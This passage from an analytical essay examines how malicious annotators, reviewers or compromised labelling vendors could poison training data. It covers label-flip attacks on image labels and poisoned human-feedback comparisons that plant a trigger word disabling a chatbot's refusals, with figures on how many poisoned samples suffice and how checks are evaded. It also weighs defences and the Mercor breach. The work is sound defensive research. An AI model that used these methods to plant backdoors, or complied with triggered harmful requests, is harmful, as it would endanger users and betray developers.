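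The most worrying result also comes from the smile dataset. Two malicious annotators, giving 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the final answers. They labelled at most 500 photographs, so they changed the answer on at least two in five of them, even though each photograph also had about eight honest labels. That is plausible only if the honest annotators were often divided, as people might well be about whether a smile is genuine. People would disagree far less often about photographs of trucks, so an attacker would have fewer divided votes to overturn.

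When 5% of annotators were malicious, Dawid and Skene's method rated the disguised attackers as highly as good honest annotators. It rated two simpler kinds of attacker much lower. Those who always gave the opposite of the answer the honest labels supported quickly received low reliability estimates, and those who answered at random received estimates of around one half.

However, a yes-or-no task doesn't test the client's best tool, which is a detailed breakdown of each annotator's errors. Dawid and Skene's method estimates only two error rates per annotator when there are two possible answers, but 90 when there are ten classes. The malicious annotators in these experiments had to keep only two error rates acceptably low. Someone labelling trucks as deer would also have to keep the rate of that specific error low, and Miao and colleagues' results don't show whether he could.

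Numerical ratings raise a similar problem. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* tested two weighted averages, one of which gives annotator $u$ the weight

$$w_u = \log \frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u},$$

where $D_u$ is the total squared distance between that annotator's ratings and the current consensus, and the sum runs over all annotators. Someone who stays close to the consensus on most items keeps $D_u$ small, which gives him a large weight to use on the few items he cares about.

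In one experiment, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The attacker chose 60 texts as targets and added four malicious annotators, about 10% of the total. Under the paper's rules, only one of them could rate each target, alongside ten honest people, and that rating had to fall within the range of the honest ones. The attack still moved the targets' final ratings by an average squared distance of 93.69, or about 10 points on the scale. Malicious annotators who gave random ratings had only a slight effect.

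The malicious annotators rated targets as honest annotators did when they had little chance of changing the results. When they made up a fifth of the workforce, they ended up with higher weights than the honest annotators.

The paper also tested two defences. In the first, the client sorts the ratings for each item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. In the second, the client removes the annotators whose absence would change the results most. Both greatly reduced the damage, but neither worked perfectly. The second did better, but it had an unfair advantage because the client knew how many annotators were malicious. With 30% malicious sources in a set of temperature forecasts, the first defence still left an average squared error of 14.57, equivalent to an error of nearly 4 degrees.

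The median won't work for classes such as trucks and deer, which have no natural order, but removing influential annotators might. A client could count how many final labels would change if it ignored a given annotator, and check whether those labels had anything in common. This would focus the check on labels that the annotator's vote changed, which is where a careful saboteur does damage. Neither group of researchers tried it on class labels. Miao and colleagues tested no defence, though they argue that filters that treat anyone who agrees with the majority as reliable, including an early version of Jagabathula and colleagues' method, would miss their malicious annotators.

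Neither attack was meant to plant a backdoor. The experiments are good evidence that a malicious annotator can earn a high reliability estimate, but much weaker evidence on whether he could keep it while corrupting the labels a backdoor needs.

### How much honest annotators differ

A client's ability to catch a rare, deliberate error depends largely on how much honest workers vary in the mistakes they make. If they almost never call a truck a deer, two or three such answers are enough to justify a closer look. But if one honest worker in twenty calls a fifth of the dogs cats, a saboteur can do the same without standing out. The attack experiments don't measure this variation, so the calculations above use a model's error rates instead.

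Some of the labels needed to answer this question already exist. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* collected 511,400 answers, and each annotator saw about 20 trucks and 20 dogs. Someone following the 1,500-change plan would label about four of their 20 trucks as deer, or about seven of their 20 dogs as cats. A researcher could count how many of the 2,557 people who passed the attention checks did anything similar. The 300-change plan would add less than one false deer label per person, so testing it would require annotators who each labelled thousands of photographs.

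The next step would be to add conspirators to a simulated workforce with those honest error rates. The client would run gold questions and class-by-class comparisons, with cut-offs that dismiss no more than 5% of honest annotators. It would then discard the flagged accounts' labels and train a model on the rest. The conspirators should know the cut-offs, and in one version they should also be able to recognise the gold questions. If FLIP's success rate fell to that of a model trained on honest labels even then, the quality-control view would be right about FLIP. Xu and colleagues' attack is the harder test because it uses so few wrong labels that the client may have nothing to flag.

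## Annotators who write the prompts and rank the answers

In chatbot training, annotators often write a message to the chatbot, read two possible replies and choose between them. A malicious annotator can therefore write a trigger into the message. Comparing several annotators' rankings may not protect the client, because in the best-known public dataset of this kind only one person ranked each pair of replies.

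### From a choice between two replies to a chatbot

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected that dataset, mostly through Mechanical Turk. In one job, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as advice on robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful one. Training then treats the less harmful reply as the better one. In both jobs, the conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, and workers typically made about four such choices per conversation.

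Researchers call a collection of such choices preference data. The developer first uses it to train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a score. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that an annotator will prefer it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, so every dishonest choice pushes the worse answer's score up and the better answer's score down.

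The developer then trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them without any human ranking, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely.

### A secret word that turns off refusals

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who exploits this process by writing harmful requests, adding a trigger word to the end of each and marking the more harmful reply as the better one. If the attack works, the chatbot complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger and refuses the rest as usual. This is more ambitious than making a model misclassify trucks, because the backdoor has to work on topics the annotator never wrote about.

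Rando and Tramèr randomly selected some of the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public data, added the trigger and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. They then trained reward models from Meta's open LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often each reward model scored the safer reply higher on about 2,200 test comparisons with and without the trigger.

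| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two sizes, 212 poisoned comparisons cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, slightly below chance. With 5% of comparisons poisoned, accuracy was about 28%. A reward model that reversed all its judgements would score about 25%, so the trigger could do little more damage. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 10% poisoned, so a client who tested only those prompts would find nothing wrong.

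The attacker needed little skill. All the triggers that Rando and Tramèr tried worked, including a single dollar sign. Poisoning randomly chosen comparisons worked about as well as poisoning those with the most harmful replies. The choice of examples mattered far more for FLIP, but in Rando and Tramèr's attack the training data contains the trigger itself, which gives the model a much easier pattern to learn.

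The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO, gave it 224 harmful requests with and without the trigger, and used an unpoisoned reward model to judge the replies. A general backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons (about 2,127), and it was stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for the 7B and 13B chatbots. Without the trigger, the chatbots' replies were on average as harmless as before.

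These were crude chatbots by current standards, and even the unpoisoned ones answered some of the published sample requests with "Sorry, what?". Rando and Tramèr also report the judge's scores rather than an attack success rate, so it's hard to say how reliably the 5% backdoor would work for an attacker.

### Why the chatbot resists

Once PPO begins, the annotator can't write or rank the chatbot's replies. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful reply only if the chatbot produces one, and a chatbot that nearly always refuses at the start will rarely do so.

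PPO also penalises the chatbot for drifting away from its starting point. If training ran to its ideal end, the odds of a harmful reply rather than a safe one would be

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{safe}})/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 1% of replies are harmful at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1. A reward model that prefers the harmful reply by 0.2 points would raise that 1% to about 7%. One that prefers it by a full point would raise it to more than 99%. A reward model can therefore rank most triggered replies the wrong way round and still have little effect, if it does so by small margins. Rando and Tramèr found that the margins grew as they poisoned more of the data.

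Another reason they suggest for the resistance is that honest annotators disagree so often about which reply is better that the training method has to tolerate many wrong rankings anyway.

Running PPO over the prompts twice lowered the threshold to 3%, or about 1,276 comparisons, but produced a weaker backdoor than 5% poisoning with a single run. Poisoning only conversations about murder also lowered the threshold to 3%, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

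Rando and Tramèr gave the attacker an important advantage by reusing the annotators' prompts during PPO, as Anthropic had done, so the trigger appeared in that stage too. A client who wrote fresh prompts for PPO would remove the trigger from that stage, and the chatbot might never learn the backdoor. But the experiment also handicapped the attacker, because the conversations came from Anthropic's chatbot rather than the one under attack. A real annotator would see how the client's chatbot responded to his prompts and could adapt them.

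### How much work 5% is

Assuming an annotator needs two minutes to write a message, read both replies and choose one, 2,127 comparisons would take 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks. The 212 comparisons that corrupted the reward model would take one working day.

One worker could plausibly have done 5% of the work. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of their data, an average of 4% each. If the harmlessness comparisons were divided the same way, an average member of this group who poisoned every comparison would fall just short of 5%. Two of them could reach 5% by poisoning five in every eight of their comparisons.

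Anthropic checked these workers mainly by reading their conversations and judging how varied and sophisticated the conversations were. It did not select workers by how often their choices matched anyone else's. When researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between two replies at random.

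Reading the conversations would probably have caught the crudest version of the attack. Suppose a worker contributed a tenth of the comparisons and poisoned half of them with the same strange word. A reader who looked at ten of the worker's messages would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. But attackers can choose less obvious triggers. *GREAT* (2025), which also assumes that the attacker is an annotator, uses angry wording in violent requests, which is much harder to notice than a strange word when the job is to provoke the chatbot.

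Gold questions, which the client writes to check annotators' rankings, don't help much here because the client doesn't know the trigger. A malicious annotator can rank the answers to all of them honestly and still give false rankings for his own prompts. Searching the prompts for harmful requests doesn't help either, as Rando and Tramèr point out, because annotators are asked to write such requests.

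The client could ask a second person to rank the same replies and discard every comparison on which the two disagree. But if honest people agree 63% of the time, the second person would agree with a deliberately reversed ranking 37% of the time. If 5% of the comparisons were poisoned at the start, the client would discard 38% of its data, and 3% of the remaining comparisons would still be poisoned. Agreement is presumably higher when one reply is plainly dangerous, so these figures may be too pessimistic for the comparisons that matter most.

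Rando and Tramèr mention a cheaper protection, which is to have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the replies. They say Bai and colleagues didn't explore it because a single annotator per prompt gave good results. Rando and Tramèr didn't test it either, but simple arithmetic suggests it would work well. If a colluding group does a fifth of the writing and a fifth of the ranking, and the client pairs people at random, honest annotators would rank four fifths of the group's triggered prompts. Most of these prompts would therefore train the reward model to prefer the safe reply when the trigger is present, which is the opposite of what the group wants. The group would need to do more than half of all ranking to have most of its triggered prompts ranked dishonestly.

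### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, removes the stage that gave the client most of its protection. It trains the chatbot directly on the annotators' choices. For each prompt with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

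where $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot now gives to a reply, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In effect, the chatbot becomes more likely to give the preferred reply and less likely to give the rejected one. If a malicious annotator has marked a harmful reply as preferred, the chatbot learns from that reply directly and doesn't have to come up with one itself.

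Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried this on the same Anthropic data with three chatbots of about 7 billion parameters. They still needed to poison 4% to 5% of the comparisons when they picked them at random, but they got a similar effect from 0.5% when they picked those with the most influence on training. GPT-4 rated how harmful the replies to triggered prompts were, from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a LLaMA-2 chatbot with 0.5% of its comparisons poisoned scored 3.42 when they were picked for influence and 2.26 when they were picked at random. Random poisoning reached 3.43 only at 4%.

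An ordinary annotator would struggle to make that choice. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a chatbot on the complete, unpoisoned dataset and used it to score every comparison, which requires other people's work as well as the attacker's own. The best comparisons for LLaMA-2 barely overlapped with those for the other two chatbots, so an annotator probably couldn't find them just by looking for pairs in which one reply is much more harmful. The 0.5% figure is a better guide to what a vendor or an insider with the finished dataset could do, and even they would need a good copy of the client's model.

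Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested newer chatbots of up to 8 billion parameters. They also studied an earlier step, supervised fine-tuning, in which the chatbot learns to imitate written examples of good replies, often also written by annotators. They took 4,500 examples of the chatbot refusing a harmful request, added a trigger to some of the requests and replaced those refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the examples (90) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Later training on honest preference data, with either PPO or DPO, removed the backdoor almost completely.

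The results were very different when they poisoned both steps. The table covers the smallest chatbot they tested, Qwen3 1.7B.

| Later training | Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 2% | 100% success |
| DPO | 0.5% (about 23) | 1% | Nearly 100% success |
| PPO | None | 5% | No meaningful success |
| PPO | 0.5% (about 23) | 5% | High success |

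Sanderson and colleagues' failure with PPO casts some doubt on Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned data into the supervised step, so their experiment resembles the last row of the table more than the one above it. They state that the attack works even when the supervised data is clean. Sanderson and colleagues found that it didn't, but they used a much smaller chatbot and a different trigger. If this result holds for larger models, an annotator who only ranks replies would struggle to backdoor a chatbot trained with PPO, even by poisoning 5% of the data.

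DPO makes a malicious annotator's job much easier. Two per cent of the comparisons is about 851, which would take 28 hours to rank at two minutes each. Sanderson and colleagues picked these comparisons at random. An annotator who both writes example replies and ranks others is more dangerous, because a handful of poisoned examples halves the number of rankings he needs. A client could reduce this risk by giving the two jobs to different people, though a colluding group could still place members in both.

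### Whether a larger dataset protects the client

All these thresholds are percentages, so they may overstate how safe large datasets are. Five per cent of a million comparisons is 50,000, which would take one person about 1,670 hours at the same pace, or most of a working year. But if the attack needs a fixed number of comparisons, whatever the dataset's size, 2,127 would still be enough and would take 71 hours.

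The best evidence that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from other kinds of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the training text they hid documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough at any size, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

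Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to what annotators do. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German when the prompt contained a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the percentage. But that experiment always included as many honest refusals as poisoned examples, whereas a real client who collected ten times as much data would normally collect more refusals as well. The German experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the added examples were ordinary questions with English answers.

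They didn't test preference data. Rando and Tramèr have a little evidence that the percentage of poisoned data does matter there. Running PPO twice with 3% of the data poisoned exposes the chatbot to more triggered prompts than running it once with 5%, yet it produced a weaker backdoor. But the chatbot may learn less from repeated prompts than from new ones, so this isn't conclusive.

The theory seems at first to favour percentages too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and co-authors that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. Their own paper studies an attacker who only reverses existing choices, under DPO, in a simplified model that scores each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a choice then always pushes the model by the same amount, however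 far training has progressed. To move the model exactly to the behaviour he wants, the attacker must reverse at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

choices, where $\|g\|$ measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from that behaviour. The pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so it normally grows with the dataset.

The use of a trigger may explain why the experiments and the theory disagree. If the attacker wants to change how the chatbot answers everyone, every honest comparison works against him. If he only wants to change how it responds to a rare word, very few honest comparisons contain that word, so adding more of them does little to correct what the chatbot has learned about it. Honest data would still have some effect, because a chatbot that learns to refuse harmful requests will tend to refuse them even with the word added. On this reasoning, the number of poisoned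 comparisons the attacker needs should grow much more slowly than the dataset, at least under DPO. Someone could check this fairly easily by repeating Sanderson and colleagues' DPO experiment with 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 comparisons.

Later training is still the client's best chance of removing a backdoor if the number of poisoned examples needed turns out to be fixed. Anthropic limits its summary of the work by Souly and colleagues to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and the paper doesn't show that the backdoors survive realistic safety training. When Souly and colleagues gave 100 examples of German questions with English answers to the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%.

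### Defences that don't depend on the annotator

Clients can also try to limit the damage without finding out who is lying. The three researchers behind the theory of reversed choices turned it into a defence, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026. It gives each comparison the score

$$s = \beta\,\|\psi(y^+) - \psi(y^-)\|,$$

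where $\psi$ stands for the features of a reply. The score measures how far a reversed choice could push the model. It is the same whichever reply the annotator picked, so he can't make a comparison look safer by changing his answer. The client decides how many dishonest choices it wants to guard against, say $K$, and removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight.

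For the simplified model, they proved a limit on how far any $K$ reversed choices can move the result, though they note that the limit may be very loose because a constant in it may be small. They have run only preliminary tests on more realistic models, all of them small. The defence helps most against an attacker who targets the most influential comparisons, and much less against one who chooses comparisons at random. If a random attacker reversed 2,127 choices with typical scores, removing the top-scoring 5% of comparisons would remove only about 106 of them.

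Looking for suspicious comparisons may not work much better. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the preference data for image generators and tests detectors that use the reward model's scores. When set to flag 5% of honest comparisons, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random picking would have caught. But that attack uses carefully optimised images, and an annotator who adds the same word to hundreds of prompts might be easier to find.

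### How much chatbots still learn from human choices

Cox's reports on OpenAI show that human ratings were still in use in 2026. The contractors who rated ChatGPT's replies couldn't write a trigger into the prompts, because the prompts came from real users. This is close to Rando and Tramèr's suggestion of separating prompt writing from ranking, as long as the contractor has no accomplice among the users. The reports give the number of contractors but not the number of comparisons they made, and it is unclear how much of a leading chatbot's training depends on their choices.

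Developers can also train models on tasks that software can mark, such as mathematics problems and computer code. This needs no reward model or human ranking, so dishonest rankings can't affect it. But an annotator who writes the tasks could still plant a backdoor. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data among the tasks is enough to plant one that bypasses a model's refusals.

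## When the labelling vendor runs the checks

The calculations for photographs assumed that someone honest hands out the work, counts the votes and marks the test questions. When a client buys finished labels, one firm may recruit the annotators, decide who sees which photograph, write and mark the test questions, combine the answers and report how well its own staff agreed. The client gets a file of labels and perhaps an agreement score, but can't tell from the file whether three people looked at each photograph, or one person did and someone filled in the other two answers.

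How much this matters depends on who in the firm is dishonest.

### A dishonest annotator in an honest firm

An honest vendor can run the usual checks better than most clients could on an open platform. It knows its staff by name, so one person can't easily hold several accounts. It can assign photographs at random, and it keeps each annotator's full record, which it needs to count their errors in each class.

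Its weak point is the size of the team. Suppose it picks three people at random from a team of $N$ for each photograph. Two colluding members will both receive a given photograph, and so outvote the third person, with probability

$$\frac{6}{N(N-1)}.$$

| Team size | Photographs the pair controls | Out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 3,333 |
| 15 | 2.9% | 1,429 |
| 30 | 0.7% | 345 |
| 100 | 0.06% | 30 |

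In a team of 15, the pair would control about 140 trucks. That is probably too few for FLIP, which mostly failed even with the best 150 labels in the collection. In a team of ten, they would control about 330, which is more worrying. The vendor can fix this cheaply by drawing on a larger pool of staff, but the client has to ask how large the pool is.

The vendor's quality staff are best placed to notice a malicious annotator. The client sees only the combined labels, so it depends on the vendor to look for saboteurs and to disclose any it finds. Even an honest vendor has a commercial reason to fire the annotator quietly and correct only the labels it knows were corrupted.

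### A reviewer who can overwrite the vote

A vendor may also let a senior reviewer settle disagreements or correct finished labels. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that three annotators label every photograph and each is 90% accurate. If the reviewer chooses the label whenever the annotators disagree, he decides about 13,550 of the 50,000 labels, or 27%. A colluding group would have to do about a third of all the labelling to decide that many by majority vote. If the reviewer sees only the photographs that got three different answers, he decides about 1,235.

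A reviewer who can edit any label in the finished file is more like the attacker in the published experiments than any annotator is. He can look through the whole collection and change the 1,500 labels that FLIP would select. Xu and colleagues' attack would require only 45 edits.

The usual checks would miss him. An agreement score describes the annotators' answers, which are honest, and the annotators also pass their gold questions.

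But a client that has the annotators' original answers can catch a malicious reviewer by recounting the votes. At least two of the three annotators would have given the correct class on about 1,458 of FLIP's 1,500 photographs and about 44 of the 45 in Xu and colleagues' attack, so the delivered labels would contradict the majority on all of those. An honest reviewer also overturns majorities that are wrong, but in this example he would have good reason to do so only about 165 times. For Xu and colleagues' attack, the client would therefore need a second person to look at roughly 210 photographs, which might take an hour.

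A careful saboteur could target only the 1,235 photographs with three different answers, where there is no majority to contradict. These make up 2.5% of the collection. Xu and colleagues reported success with 10% of it, and it is unknown how well their attack would work with 2.5%.

The recount also fails if the reviewer can edit the original answers, so they have to go into a log that he can't change. The client needs its own copy of that log. The annotators might also notice altered labels if the firm ever showed them the final file.

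### A compromised or hostile vendor

Recounting votes doesn't help if the vendor's managers, or intruders who control its systems, want the labels to be wrong. They can have one person label everything honestly, then change 1,500 of the answers and make up two more sets with a realistic number of disagreements. Any agreement score the client calculated from these would look normal. Digital signatures on each answer wouldn't help either if the vendor issued the signing keys, because it could sign in its employees' names.

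Gold questions still work if the client writes them, hides them among the ordinary items and marks them itself. The client is then testing the vendor as a whole, which takes far fewer questions than testing annotators one by one, at about 380 questions each. Suppose an honest vendor's finished labels are wrong 1% of the time and a hostile one changes another 3%. With 200 gold photographs drawn at random from the collection, a client that flagged the vendor at five or more errors would catch the hostile vendor about 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about 5% of the time.

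This test would probably miss 45 changed labels, since the 200 photographs have only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them. The client also can't reuse its gold photographs. An annotator might forget a picture he saw last month, but a vendor holds every file it has received and can search for duplicates by computer.

The client can keep more control by running the labelling software itself, as Meta did with Sama's staff in Nairobi. Each answer then goes into the client's records before a supervisor can change it. Hostile managers would have to tell their annotators to mislabel particular photographs, which is hard to keep secret. But it would be unwise to rely on staff speaking up. The woman whom Arends interviewed said that after the Swedish report on Meta's glasses, managers went looking for whoever had talked and threatened to "deal with" them. An intruder with stolen logins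 could also submit answers in the annotators' names without involving them.

The buyer can also get the three votes from three different firms, or have someone independent relabel a sample. Either makes it much harder for one firm to control the result, provided the firms really are separate.

### Who does the work

It is often hard to establish that two suppliers are separate. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, the report behind SOMO's count of labelling companies, Silva traced the suppliers of five large technology firms. Of the 30 suppliers listed, Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each, so at least nine must work for more than one of those three clients. A single compromised vendor could therefore reach several developers.

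Silva had to compile the list from press reports, union statements and company publications, and it is probably incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Clients know which firms they pay, but they may not know whom those firms pay in turn. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies registered in tax havens. Two vendors with different names could therefore send the same photograph to the same office.

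The annotators may know equally little about the client. Futurism reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train AI models, doesn't tell them whose model they are working on. This makes it harder for a saboteur to target a particular developer, but an honest contractor who sees a supervisor altering answers also doesn't know which developer to warn.

Vendors listed on a cloud company's marketplace have had some screening. Silva found that Amazon reviews the cybersecurity and technology controls of the labelling firms it recommends, and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. These checks protect the client's photographs from theft, but are much less relevant to whether a reviewer can overwrite a label without leaving a record.

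### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, whose clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. According to LiteLLM, as reported in TechInformed, two malicious versions of the library appeared on 24 March after someone took over a maintainer's account. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the date as 27 March and reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that the intruders reached Mercor with a stolen credential for its private network.

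An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. According to Hartman, the gang listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, writes that the gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the thieves had obtained clients' datasets.

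According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, Mercor confirmed the breach within days and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but its spokesperson did not say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data. The company later acknowledged that the breach had compromised sensitive personal data of clients and customers, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation with outside forensic experts.

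A Meta spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that Meta had stopped working with Mercor and begun its own investigation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects going, according to The Next Web. The developers' main reported worry was that Mercor's files might have shown competitors how each client selects its data and instructs its annotators.

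There seems to be no published evidence that the intruders altered any training data. Social Media Today wrote that the breach could have compromised data integrity, but gave no example of a changed label or rating. Theft for ransom is enough to explain what the hackers are known to have done, and they had no obvious reason to edit a client's data.

They may have had the opportunity, though. Hartman cites research by the security company Wiz on TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack. Within 24 hours of confirming that stolen credentials worked, the group was listing its victims' databases and file stores. Reading a file doesn't require permission to change it, but an intruder who could do both could make 45 edits in minutes. If the vendor kept its gold questions on the same systems, the intruder could copy those too.

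Investigators could settle such a question for LiteLLM itself by using digital fingerprints to compare every release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the original source code. They found no further tampering. A client could do the same with labels only if it had received a copy, or at least a fingerprint, of them before the break-in. Ratings and written answers from experts are even harder to check, since each item may have only one person's opinion and therefore no majority vote to recount.

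### What vendors can say for themselves

Unlike anonymous platforms, vendors know who their workers are, which answers much of this. The woman Arends interviewed said that Sama's employees checked in with a biometric scan and that Meta's software tracked even their bathroom breaks. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that it collected background checks, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers, and shared monitoring data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims, which it calls speculative. A vendor that keeps records like these can stop one person from posing as five and can trace a wrong answer to the person who gave it. For sensitive government work, a client can also insist on staff with security clearances, which should make it harder to place a saboteur in the team.

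These measures work best against a dishonest annotator, although a screenshot of him labelling a truck as a deer doesn't show whether he meant to. The measures do little to stop a dishonest reviewer who is trusted and has passed the same background check, and nothing to stop an intruder who breaks in remotely. Collecting passports and face scans also gives thieves more data to steal.

Vendors also risk losing much of their revenue if they are caught. Silva found that one client can account for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. When Google ended its contract with the labelling firm Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30% of its revenue and at least 100 employees lost their jobs. Clients can leave before anyone has proved harm. After Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of Scale AI, another large vendor, Google cut its ties with the firm, reportedly to keep Meta from seeing Google's data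 and plans. Scale AI says it is still independent. On this evidence, a vendor caught planting a backdoor would probably go out of business.

This is a strong reason to doubt that a vendor's owners would sabotage an important client for money. It applies much less to a single supervisor who has a grudge or has been bribed, because he doesn't bear the firm's losses. It also depends on someone finding the backdoor and tracing it to the right supplier, which could take years, and by then the supplier may no longer exist. Sama is liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). A contract that makes the vendor liable for bad labels is worth little once the vendor has no money, and the vendor's records of who labelled what may also be gone.

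### What governments ask of data suppliers

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint advice on protecting AI training data. The advice, as published by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025), covers data for training chatbots on human feedback as well as ordinary datasets. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add entries to but not remove them from, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". They also want each person who revises the data to sign the revision.

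This is close to what a client needs against a reviewer who overwrites labels. It would show who changed the label from truck to deer and preserve the original answer. It doesn't protect against a hostile vendor that controls everyone's signing keys.

The agencies also advise clients to consider demanding a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset, stating that the supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data. An honest vendor could sign this truthfully while employing a saboteur it hadn't discovered, and a hostile vendor would lie.

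This advice never discusses annotators, or the firms that employ them, as possible attackers. It does warn that third parties who collect or curate data may corrupt it on purpose, and it tells organisations to guard against insiders after receiving the data. But its detailed examples concern material from the internet, such as buying an expired web address for as little as 60 dollars and replacing the images that a public dataset links to.

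A second set of joint advice, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026), deals with suppliers more directly. The agencies tell organisations to identify their suppliers' subcontractors, require suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them, and consider writing audit rights into contracts. A client with audit rights could ask to see the original votes. The agencies also point out that fingerprints and signatures can't reveal changes made before the supplier published the data, which is when a dishonest vendor would make them.

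Oddly, however, the agencies discuss inaccurate labelling only as a form of low-quality data. They match each risk to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. Deliberate poisoning of training data matches five entries, and the agencies describe one of its effects as a malicious response to a specific feature, which is effectively a backdoor. For low-quality data, the entry is "None (not an intentional attack)". A client who followed the advice literally would treat a mislabelled truck as a quality problem and leave it to the vendor's quality department, where a dishonest reviewer might handle it.

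## What is known of annotators who cheat, collude or sabotage

Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments, in models they had trained for the purpose. In the Mercor breach, intruders may have had the chance to change labels, but nobody has shown that they did. The closest case to real sabotage is the contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst replies, but that person had no trigger in mind. None of these is a documented case of an annotator or vendor planting a backdoor in a deployed model, and the misconduct on record is mostly cheating for money.

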